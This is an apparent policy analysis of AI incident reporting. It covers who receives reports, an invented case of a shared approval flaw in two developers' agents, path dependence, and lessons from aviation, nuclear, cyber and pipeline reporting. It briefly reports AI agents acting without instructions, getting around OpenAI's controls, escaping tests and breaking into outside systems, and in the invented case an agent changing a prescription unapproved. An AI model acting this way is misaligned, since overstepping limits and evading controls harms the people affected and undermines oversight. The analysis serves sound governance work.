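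Another weakness of giving reports to a regulator, Wei and Heim point out, is that it may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad. Agencies without regulatory powers generally face less of this pressure, which is one reason for using a neutral body like the one NASA runs for aviation. However, the poor take-up of the railway version shows that neutrality doesn't guarantee participation.

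Keeping the organisations separate is closest to the current American arrangement. It protects candour in the industry forum and avoids giving one organisation too much power, but it depends on officials relaying messages. Bommasani and colleagues recommend sharing reports with agencies with authority and expertise in the relevant field. A health regulator, for example, would know much better than an AI office which hospitals to call first.

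A joint team seems best for incidents that are still causing harm, because the people who can stop the model and the people who can warn its victims are already talking to each other. It is less suitable for routine near misses, which don't need an immediate response and may be described more honestly by companies to a neutral body. A government could reasonably have both a joint team and a neutral body. The joint team shouldn't include the regulator's enforcement staff, because they would still know what a company had admitted even if the admission were inadmissible as evidence.

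### A flaw that two developers share

Suppose Birch and Alder build their agents with the same free software component, which asks a person to approve risky actions. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, the component sends the agent an empty reply, which both companies' models treat as permission.

Birch discovers this and warns its sharing forum on Monday 7 June 2027. Alder's engineers reproduce the flaw on Thursday 10 June and begin searching old logs. On Monday 14 June they find that one of Alder's agents changed a pharmacy customer's prescription in May without approval, and that the customer ended up in hospital.

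Alder knows about the flaw by 10 June at the latest, but it doesn't know about the injury until 14 June. In Wei and Heim's terms, the flaw is an "issue", a dangerous condition in a system, and the injury is an "incident", an event that harmed someone or could have done so. Neither California nor New York requires Alder to report the flaw alone. The injury probably qualifies as a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so Alder would have to report it within 72 hours in New York, by 17 June, and within 15 days in California, by 29 June.

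If New York's clock started when Birch's message arrived, Alder's report would be due on 10 June, four days before it knew that anyone had been hurt. That would be the accidental trigger the Forum fears. But if the clock started only when Alder actually discovered the incident, Alder could avoid the duty by never searching its logs. A better rule would give Alder seven days to search after a credible warning that people could be hurt. If Alder didn't search, the law would treat it as knowing whatever a reasonable search would have shown.

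This rule could work under any of the four arrangements. What differs is how quickly everyone else hears about the flaw.

With a single agency, Birch sends its warning to the organisation that could fine it. Birch's lawyers might spend three days on the wording, delaying the warning from 7 June to 10 June. The agency could then call Alder within minutes and make sure both companies warned their customers. But if it forgot to call Alder, the same agency would later have to investigate why nobody had warned the pharmacy.

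With separate organisations, Alder hears on 7 June, but the regulator may hear nothing until Alder reports the injury on 17 June. Even then, the report might describe an isolated problem at one pharmacy without mentioning that Birch's agents have the same flaw. The security agency hears only if the regulator thinks to tell it. Companies that use the component but don't belong to the forum may have to wait for a public announcement.

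A neutral body would remove Birch's name and send the warning on 8 June to every developer likely to use the component, including those outside the forum. It could tell the regulator about the flaw without saying who found it. Alder would still have to report the injury to the regulator under its own name. The main weakness is that competitors may recognise Birch's style of testing or guess that Birch found the flaw.

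A joint team would get the warning on 7 June and ask Alder to test for the flaw that afternoon. It could bring in the component's maintainers and help health officials find out which pharmacies use the agents. But once a dozen people from six organisations know about a danger, each may assume that somebody else has called the pharmacies, so the team leader should assign that task to one named person.

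### Who warns the users

Birch doesn't have a list of Alder's customers, so each developer has to contact its own. The component's maintainers should warn everyone else. They all need to agree on when to send the warnings, because an attacker who learned of the flaw could delay the approval requests and make an unprotected agent act without permission. By Friday 11 June, a day after Alder confirmed the flaw, customers should have a short instruction to stop agents from taking risky actions unless a person is watching. This instruction can go out before the repair is ready.

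It is less obvious who must tell the pharmacy's own customers. They have probably never heard of Alder, and only the pharmacy knows who collected a prescription. People also tend to report problems to the company they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. The injured customer would therefore most likely complain to the pharmacy, which needs a way to pass the complaint to Alder.

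This division of work was unclear to people in the field as well. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. The agenda included a panel on roles and responsibilities "in the era of AI Agents". NIST published the resulting report, IR 8621, on 2 November. In its summary, NIST says that coordination and responsibilities across developers, deployers and users still need clarifying. The further work it lists includes monitoring, evidence collection, resources to help developers prepare, and an update to NIST's cybersecurity response guidelines.

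The workshop's participants saw the problem coming two months before agents attacked Hugging Face. Sidhu and colleagues explain that developers can't do this work alone because the signs of an incident may be spread among partner companies, cloud providers and businesses that build on a model, and none of them can see all the signs. Contracts could fill part of the gap until governments do. For example, Alder's contract with the pharmacy could state who will stop the agent, who will contact patients and how quickly each company must tell the other about a suspected injury.

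### Duplicate reports

Alder reports the injury to two states and perhaps to a federal channel. The pharmacy may have to tell a health regulator, and the injured customer can use California's public portal. A careless analyst could count these reports as five incidents.

Overlapping reporting rules can become complicated, as they have in cybersecurity. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes a panel that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, held in July 2026. One or two of the six panelists, from financial services, said that a single incident could require a report to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, another within 24 to 72 hours under a proposed critical infrastructure rule, and a third within four business days under securities rules. Each rule defines an incident differently. Because so few people said this, it illustrates the problem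 but doesn't show how common it is.

The overlap may soon grow. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported in September that the government expected to move forward with the critical infrastructure rule soon, although important details were still uncertain. An electricity company that ran an AI agent could then have to report an event as a cyber incident while the agent's developer reported the same event as an AI incident.

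Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center as a practical remedy. Companies can report an oil spill, a railway accident or suspicious activity at sea to the center, which sends each report to the agencies that need it. On a smaller scale, American electricity companies can use an Energy Department form to meet a separate reporting requirement under the industry's reliability standards.

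An AI reporting desk could combine these ideas. Alder would send one short notice by the earliest deadline, and the desk would copy it to every authority entitled to see it. Each authority could then ask for anything else its law requires. The desk would also give the event a number for the pharmacy and the customer to quote, so analysts could merge their accounts. The analysts should keep duplicate reports, which may add details.

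Different authorities need different levels of detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests varying the detail according to whether a report is for publication, for reproducing the failure or for a court case. It also recommends using broad categories instead of narrative text, to protect privacy. Categories would make reports easier to merge, but an unfamiliar failure may fit none of them, so at least the confidential version needs room for a plain description.

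### Reports that cross borders

Incidents can also affect countries that have no one to receive a report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 records on serious incident reporting outside the US and China. Only 27 were of provisions that imposed or recommended some kind of reporting duty, and the other 78 noted that there was no provision. Australia had 45 provisions on general-purpose AI and the United Kingdom had 44, but each had only two on reporting serious incidents. Israel had only eight provisions, three of which were on reporting.

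A developer's home authority won't necessarily tell other governments about an incident. California's law doesn't include foreign governments among the bodies with which officials may share incident reports. Britain learned of the cryptographic weaknesses through classified channels, but a country without such close ties to the US might have heard about them from the news.

International systems in other industries are better at spreading lessons than urgent warnings. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires a country to have a national reporting system before it can join the agency's own. National bodies then filter the reports they receive and pass on whatever is useful elsewhere. This arrangement would suit a general finding, such as that agents tend to treat silence as permission, but it would be a poor way to deliver an urgent warning, such as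 telling a pharmacy in Melbourne to switch off its agent that night.

For that, Alder should call the pharmacy directly and copy in an Australian official. The two governments would also need to agree in advance who leads. It makes sense for the authority in the developer's country to oversee stopping the model, since it has legal power over the company, and for the authority where people are at risk to decide what to tell them. If the American office wants Australia to keep the method secret, it should mark that part of the message confidential and let anyone pass on the safety instruction.

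## Why early rules persist, and what major incidents change

Governments could still redesign AI information sharing, incident reporting and incident response fairly easily, because few companies or officials have built much around the current rules. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum says it expects today's norms and institutions to become "difficult to revise if and when a major incident forces reactive decision-making", though it offers no evidence for this. It therefore wants designers to get them right from the outset.

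The warning combines three claims:

- Early norms persist.
- Major incidents force hurried decisions.
- Hurried decisions extend the existing system instead of redesigning it.

The Forum's conclusion depends on the third claim, although the Forum doesn't state it. If governments responded to a crisis by starting from scratch, careful work on today's definitions would soon be wasted.

The Forum's members also have an interest in how long rules last. The Forum wants companies to help define the events they will have to report, and a company gains more from shaping the first definition if nobody changes it later.

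### How rules become hard to change

Political scientists call a process path dependent if each step in one direction makes it harder to turn back. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates this with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw changes the share of red balls from a half to either a third or two thirds. The hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point. The final mix of colours can be almost anything, and it depends largely on the early draws, which are mostly luck.

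Pierson borrows four causes of path dependence from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology. All four could affect Birch, the invented developer, under California's reporting law:

- Set-up costs: Birch has to write procedures, train its on-call staff and program its alerts around California's four kinds of critical safety incident. If the definition changes, it must pay for much of this again.
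- Learning: After a few borderline cases, Birch's lawyers and state officials know how to interpret the definition, and some of that knowledge would be useless under a new one.
- Coordination: Birch saves work if other states use the same definition.
- Expectations: If Birch expects other states to copy California, it builds its systems for California's definition, then has a reason to lobby those states to copy it.

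Legislators strengthen the coordination effect when they copy another state's legal text. Copying saves drafting time and gives companies one standard, but it also reproduces gaps, such as the one for stolen weights. Authorities also have a reason to keep an old definition, because changing it makes figures harder to compare across years.

States can get stuck with a shared definition even when a better one exists. Suppose the better definition is worth 3 units a year to any state that adopts it, but the state loses 1 unit a year for every other state whose definition no longer matches. If three states share the old definition, a state that switches alone gains 3 and loses 2, so it should switch. If five states share it, switching alone gains 3 and loses 4, so each state should stay, even though each would gain 3 if they all switched together.

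A national government can sometimes order everyone to switch at once. Pierson gives the example of Britain's move to the metric system, but warns that this was a relatively easy case because the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch together. Congress could similarly replace the states' AI definitions with a single federal one, but companies would still have to pay to retrain staff and rebuild systems.

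Pierson thinks path dependence is often stronger in politics than in markets. A state with a bad reporting law rarely loses anything as quickly as a company with a bad product can lose customers to a competitor. Politicians also face the difficulties of reform now, while their successors get much of the benefit. In 1981, Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Legislators may also deliberately make laws hard to change so that their opponents can't easily undo them.

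The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that a bad path matters only if people could have chosen a better one with what they knew at the time. They argue that markets usually prevent such mistakes, because investors can profit from the better option. Pierson replies that this doesn't work well for public institutions. An investor can't, for example, buy a poor reporting law, improve it and sell it at a profit.

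According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators started with a broader version of SB 53 and narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, partly by limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to events that caused harm. They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. The narrower bill may have been the only one that could pass, but its gaps were at least partly deliberate and not just a result of how little was known early on.

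### How disasters can open the way

The main rival account comes from John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach a government's agenda. He described three streams that usually run separately: problems that need attention, policies that experts have proposed, and the political mood. When the three meet, they briefly open a "policy window" in which change is possible. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that the strongest proposals are well thought out, technically workable and easy to carry out. When a window opens, governments may therefore adopt a mediocre plan that is ready over a better one that is not yet written.

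A disaster can create an opportunity for policy change by drawing attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why only some change policy. He calls a sudden, rare and harmful event a "potential focusing event" because nobody can be sure beforehand how much attention it will get.

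*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, 2021), a later review of this research, reports that a single event usually isn't enough to open a window for policy change, and that windows tend to open after governments accumulate experience of a problem. Events have more influence when they are sudden or severe, or when people can explain them in a way that points to a particular solution. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to a substantially different oil pollution law the next year. School shootings get a great deal of attention but seldom lead to new policy, because the opposing sides compete to define the problem.

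A new law doesn't necessarily mean anyone has learned much. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters just give existing institutions more money without examining whether they work. This supports the Forum's implicit claim that hurried decisions extend existing arrangements, but the Exxon Valdez case suggests they don't always do so.

Kingdon's and Pierson's accounts are compatible, because a disaster can make politicians willing to act without making it easier to replace an agency or retrain an industry. One would then expect politicians to change whatever is easy to change, add new duties to the old ones, and keep most of the institutions.

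### Four reporting systems after a disaster

Aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity and pipelines all changed how they share or report information after a major event.

| | Before | Event | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Airlines had no dependable way to share near misses with one another | TWA Flight 514 crash, December 1974 | A protected reporting programme in 1975, which NASA took over in 1976 | The FAA kept its power to punish pilots |
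| Nuclear power | Plants reported events, but nobody studied them systematically | Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | An industry body to share lessons; one-hour notices to the regulator | The same regulator, still led by five commissioners |
| Cybersecurity | Voluntary sharing, which the government promoted from 1998 | SolarWinds, December 2020; Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A 2022 law that makes reporting compulsory once its rule takes effect | Sharing centres and voluntary reports |
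| Pipelines | Voluntary security guidelines | Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Compulsory reports within 12 hours, later 24 | The new duty to report |

#### Aviation

All 92 people on TWA Flight 514 died on 1 December 1974 when the plane hit a mountain near Washington. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had recently started an internal programme that encouraged anonymous reports, according to NASA's newsletter. The airline warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for passing the warning to other airlines.

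After the crash, the NTSB recommended an incident reporting system, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The FAA first tried a programme, announced on 8 April 1975, about four months after the crash, that gave pilots and controllers immunity from discipline if they reported promptly. It had started an earlier immunity programme in January 1968, as *FAA History Lesson* (2008) notes. But under the new programme, pilots still had to report to the agency that could punish them.

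That August, the FAA agreed to hand the reports to NASA, which began operating the system on 15 April 1976, more than 16 months after the crash. The hurried decision did extend what existed, but the FAA replaced the most important part within a year, before many people had got used to it.

The FAA revised the rules again in 1979, without another disaster prompting it. It thought the immunity was too broad, so it allowed itself to record violations but kept the protection from fines and suspensions. Pilots kept using the system. Reports rose from about 3,000 a year at the start to 32,000 by 1997, and now generally exceed 10,000 a month.

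NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists the original principles of its aviation safety reporting system as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent, and all four still apply. Path dependence may be part of the reason, since anyone who replaced the system would lose the trust it has built with pilots over decades. But people also keep rules that work, so a rule's survival doesn't show that they are stuck with it.

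#### Nuclear power

Nuclear power had the opposite problem, because its regulator was already receiving reports. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and shut off emergency cooling, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no damage. The plant reported this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In February 1978, an engineer at the company that built the reactor warned colleagues that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake with much worse results.

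The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose reactor came from the same company. On 28 March 1979 a similar valve stuck open there, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as those at Davis-Besse had done. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted. A clear instruction based on Davis-Besse might well have prevented the meltdown, although the operators also had confusing instruments and poor training.

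After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had collected much information about operating problems without systematically evaluating it. Nine months after the accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share lessons among their operators. In 1980 the NRC began requiring plants to notify it of significant events within an hour. The presidential commission also recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but the government kept a five-member commission and gave the chair more power.

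The new institute was a real change, and companies built it quickly. They probably acted partly out of self-interest, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. They also controlled the institute, while changing the NRC's leadership required politicians to agree. The AI industry could set up a body to study near misses much faster than Congress could reorganise a regulator, but that body would still need to reach people outside the industry.

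#### Cybersecurity

In May 1998, President Clinton issued a directive encouraging companies to create centres for sharing information about cyber threats. Later laws made it safer for companies to volunteer information, but Congress didn't create a general duty for critical infrastructure companies to report incidents until March 2022, almost 24 years after the directive. Each improvement to voluntary sharing may have made compulsory reporting seem less necessary.

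Several events changed this. In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had compromised SolarWinds software used by many government agencies. The following May, a ransomware attack stopped Colonial Pipeline from delivering fuel to much of the eastern US. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) says that concerns after these attacks prompted the move to compulsory reporting, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it more urgent. This fits DeLeo and colleagues' finding that one event usually isn't enough.

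Congress used a window of political opportunity to pass the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, but settling the details has taken much longer. The act requires companies to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It left the cybersecurity agency CISA to decide which companies and incidents to cover. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. The White House received the final version for review on 1 October 2026 and still hadn't approved it on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

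Many people who commented on the proposed CIRCIA rule wanted it to cover less, require less work and fit better with other federal rules. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the final version into existing requirements. This is sensible, but it also means that older rules limit the new one, because the definitions agencies already use shape it even if those agencies don't oppose the law.

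#### Pipelines

The Colonial Pipeline attack also led to a rule that came much sooner. On 27 May 2021, 20 days after the attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. Its previous guidelines had been voluntary. The order ran for one year, so TSA had to reconsider it in May 2022. TSA kept the duty but extended the deadline to 24 hours, the same deadline it had set for railways in the meantime.

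#### What the four cases support

In these cases, long-standing rules changed after a disaster, and hurried rules changed again later. The Forum is therefore too pessimistic if it means that incidents generally make rules harder to revise. Its claim fits institutions better, since the FAA, the NRC and TSA all remained in charge after the disasters, and most of the changes added new duties or a new body alongside them.

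Deadlines seem fairly easy to change, at least when the change gives companies more time. After a year, TSA doubled the time companies had to report, and the US road safety regulator has also relaxed the deadline in its automated-vehicle order. When no disaster is in the news, companies usually care more than the public does about the details of a reporting rule. A loose rule may therefore be harder to tighten than a strict one is to relax, though the FAA did narrow pilots' immunity in 1979.

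Legislators writing AI rules should probably spend more effort deciding who receives reports, and what that recipient may do with them, than choosing between a 48-hour and a 72-hour deadline. If they pick the wrong recipient, they should replace it early, as the FAA did.

Four cases can't establish how often disasters lead to reform. People remember these cases partly because something changed afterwards, and few historians write about the failure to create a reporting system.

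### AI rules since July 2026

AI has had a shorter and milder test. The attack on Hugging Face was sudden and revealed a danger that could become much worse, but nobody died and the public learned about it in stages. DeLeo and colleagues found that warning signs that accumulate quickly can attract attention much as a sudden disaster does. The 2026 incidents seem closer to that pattern. The White House didn't demand immediate disclosure until October, after several companies had admitted to similar incidents, though the direct trigger was Anthropic's visa applications.

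| | Before the July attack | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's definition | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same |
| New York's definition | California's, to apply from January 2027 | The same |
| EU definition | "Serious incident", based mainly on harm | The same, with an unresolved dispute over escaped tests |
| US federal definition | None specifically for an agent's uninstructed actions | "Control incident" and "control near miss", both voluntary |
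| Recipients | California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office | Both of these, federal channels for voluntary reports and a federal process still in design |
| Sharing among developers | A voluntary agreement among the Forum's members | No public sign of a change to the agreement |
| Public disclosure | Mostly the company's choice | Still mostly the company's choice, but with more detailed reports |

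The compulsory definitions survived, and most of the new activity was voluntary. That fits the prediction that governments add to existing rules before replacing them. But the federal definition of a control incident was a substantial change, because it covers an agent that escapes its limits without hurting anyone. Hoefer describes the new vocabulary as the start of a shared way to say what went wrong. If developers build their monitoring around this vocabulary, legislators may later find adopting it easier than inventing a new definition.

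New York revised its rule before the July attack. The bill legislators passed in 2025 counted some events as incidents even if nobody was hurt, such as a model acting without a user's request or the theft of its weights. The event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, for which the bill set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the amended law uses California's definition instead.

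The original wording might well have covered the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents acted without instructions and got around OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could have disputed whether the attack showed a greater risk of critical harm. New York could change its definition easily because no company had yet reported under it. The change brought it into a group of states with matching definitions, and leaving that group will be harder. New York kept its own 72-hour deadline, which is further evidence that deadlines are easier to vary than definitions.

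Five months is too short to conclude that California's definition will last. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and the legislature's session ended on 31 August, so legislators had less than six weeks to write and pass an amendment. OpenAI's later request for a stronger law also removes one source of opposition, at least in principle. NASA started receiving reports more than 16 months after TWA Flight 514, and Congress passed a cyber reporting law 15 months after the SolarWinds attack was discovered.

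The timing also makes it hard to tell what the July attack caused. The AI Office made its first formal requests in August, when its enforcement powers began under a timetable that legislators had set two years earlier, so the requests may not have been a response to the attack. The attack probably affected which questions the office asked and how urgently.

Voluntary disclosure has changed unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed reports on their incidents. They also joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in committing to four layers of controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. But Fischer and Presta note that Google disclosed its model's break-ins only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Companies have more reason to disclose incidents than they did in June, but they still decide when to do so.

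Fischer and Presta also describe an older law that fits AI agents badly, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It requires proof that an attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded authorised access. When Congress passed it, legislators could reasonably assume that a person was responsible for a break-in. If an agent acts without instructions, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone had the necessary intent. Reporting laws could have the same problem in a few years if legislators tailor them too closely to the agents of 2026.

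### Ways to keep rules open to revision

Legislators can make rules easier to change instead of choosing between a perfect first law and a hurried one after a disaster, but every way of doing so also creates uncertainty for companies or another opportunity for lobbying.

#### Review dates

A review date makes officials reconsider a rule even if nothing has gone wrong. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's technology department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New definitions could change who has to report, but the required review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The department could therefore do everything the law requires without considering why the July attack didn't count as one.

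The direct cost of a review is mostly staff time, but a fixed date lets lobbyists prepare in advance, and legislators can ignore the recommendations. California should at least have the review cover the definition of an incident and require the legislature to hold a hearing on the results.

#### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause is stronger because the rule ends unless somebody renews it. This worked fairly well for pipelines, where TSA could revise the deadline when it renewed its own order. It has worked badly for the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law, which has lapsed once and been extended for short periods while Congress argued about other provisions.

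The effect of an expiry date depends on who has to renew the rule. If one agency can renew it, the agency has to reconsider the rule before it lapses. If renewal needs both houses of Congress, a few opponents can demand a weaker rule, or something unrelated, in exchange for their votes. Expiry dates therefore suit reporting deadlines and temporary lists of reportable events better than they suit the basic duty to report or the legal protections that sharing depends on.

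#### Delegated definitions

Legislators can also set a general duty and let an agency define the details. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced that power with annual recommendations from the technology department. This protects companies from sudden changes, but any update requires a new law.

Delegation can also be slow, as CISA's unfinished rule shows, and it moves lobbying to where fewer people are watching. Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* presented the White House review as a last chance to engage. A large company can easily hire a law firm to take part, but a town's water company probably can't. Agencies should publish a record of who asked for which changes. Legislators could let an interim definition apply if the agency misses its deadline.

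A narrower power might work better for AI. California could let its emergency office add a new kind of reportable event for 12 months. The addition would then expire unless legislators adopted it. After July 2026, the office could have added cases where an agent breaks into outside systems during a test. Companies would have less certainty, but they would know that the change was temporary and limited to one kind of event.

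#### Pilots

The Forum piloted its sharing agreement with its own members before trying to include others. A pilot limits the damage from mistakes and lets participants learn what information they need, but everyone outside it may wait years for the protection.

A pilot can also become permanent by default. Participants have paid the set-up costs and learned its procedures, so they have good reasons to oppose a different design. Organisers can reduce this risk by setting an end date and deciding in advance what would count as failure. They should also include at least one likely victim in the pilot, such as a hosting company, because developers may not notice when a warning is useless to anyone else.

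#### Versioned forms

Changing a form is usually much easier than changing a law. On 9 November 2026, CISA released a revised form for cyber incidents while its compulsory rule was still under review. The form now asks whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or social engineering (tricking people). It also describes attackers' behaviour in terms taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. CISA hopes this will help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate.

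An AI authority could use the same approach to add questions on a topic, such as messages between agents, as soon as it learned the topic mattered. Each version of the questions needs a number and a date so that analysts know which ones a company answered. Companies would have to update their software, and frequent changes would make the figures harder to compare. The authority could limit these problems by keeping a few core questions fixed and changing the rest once a year, except in an emergency.

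A new form can't require anyone to report an event that the law doesn't cover. CISA didn't say whether it would use its form under the pending rule, so a company that builds its systems around the form now may have to rebuild them.

#### Plans agreed before a crisis

If Kingdon is right, reformers should write their proposals before a policy window opens. Legislators could prepare an amendment that adds a few near misses to the list of reportable events, ask developers and likely victims to test it on the incidents of 2026, and publish the results. After a disaster, they would still need to check whether the amendment fitted what had happened, but they wouldn't have to write a definition in a week.

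The Forum gives companies similar advice about incident response, saying that those with tested procedures and established contacts are better prepared than those that build them under pressure. The same reasoning applies to lawmaking. It weakens the Forum's case for settling everything now, because a government can start with an imperfect rule if it has a better one ready.

Preparing plans in advance also has risks. A plan designed for AI agents escaping from tests may be useless after an AI-assisted biological attack, but officials may use it anyway because it is available. Companies can also afford to prepare more proposals than charities or small towns can, so they may have written the best-prepared plan available after a disaster. Governments could pay independent researchers to draft alternatives, and publish every draft early enough for debate.
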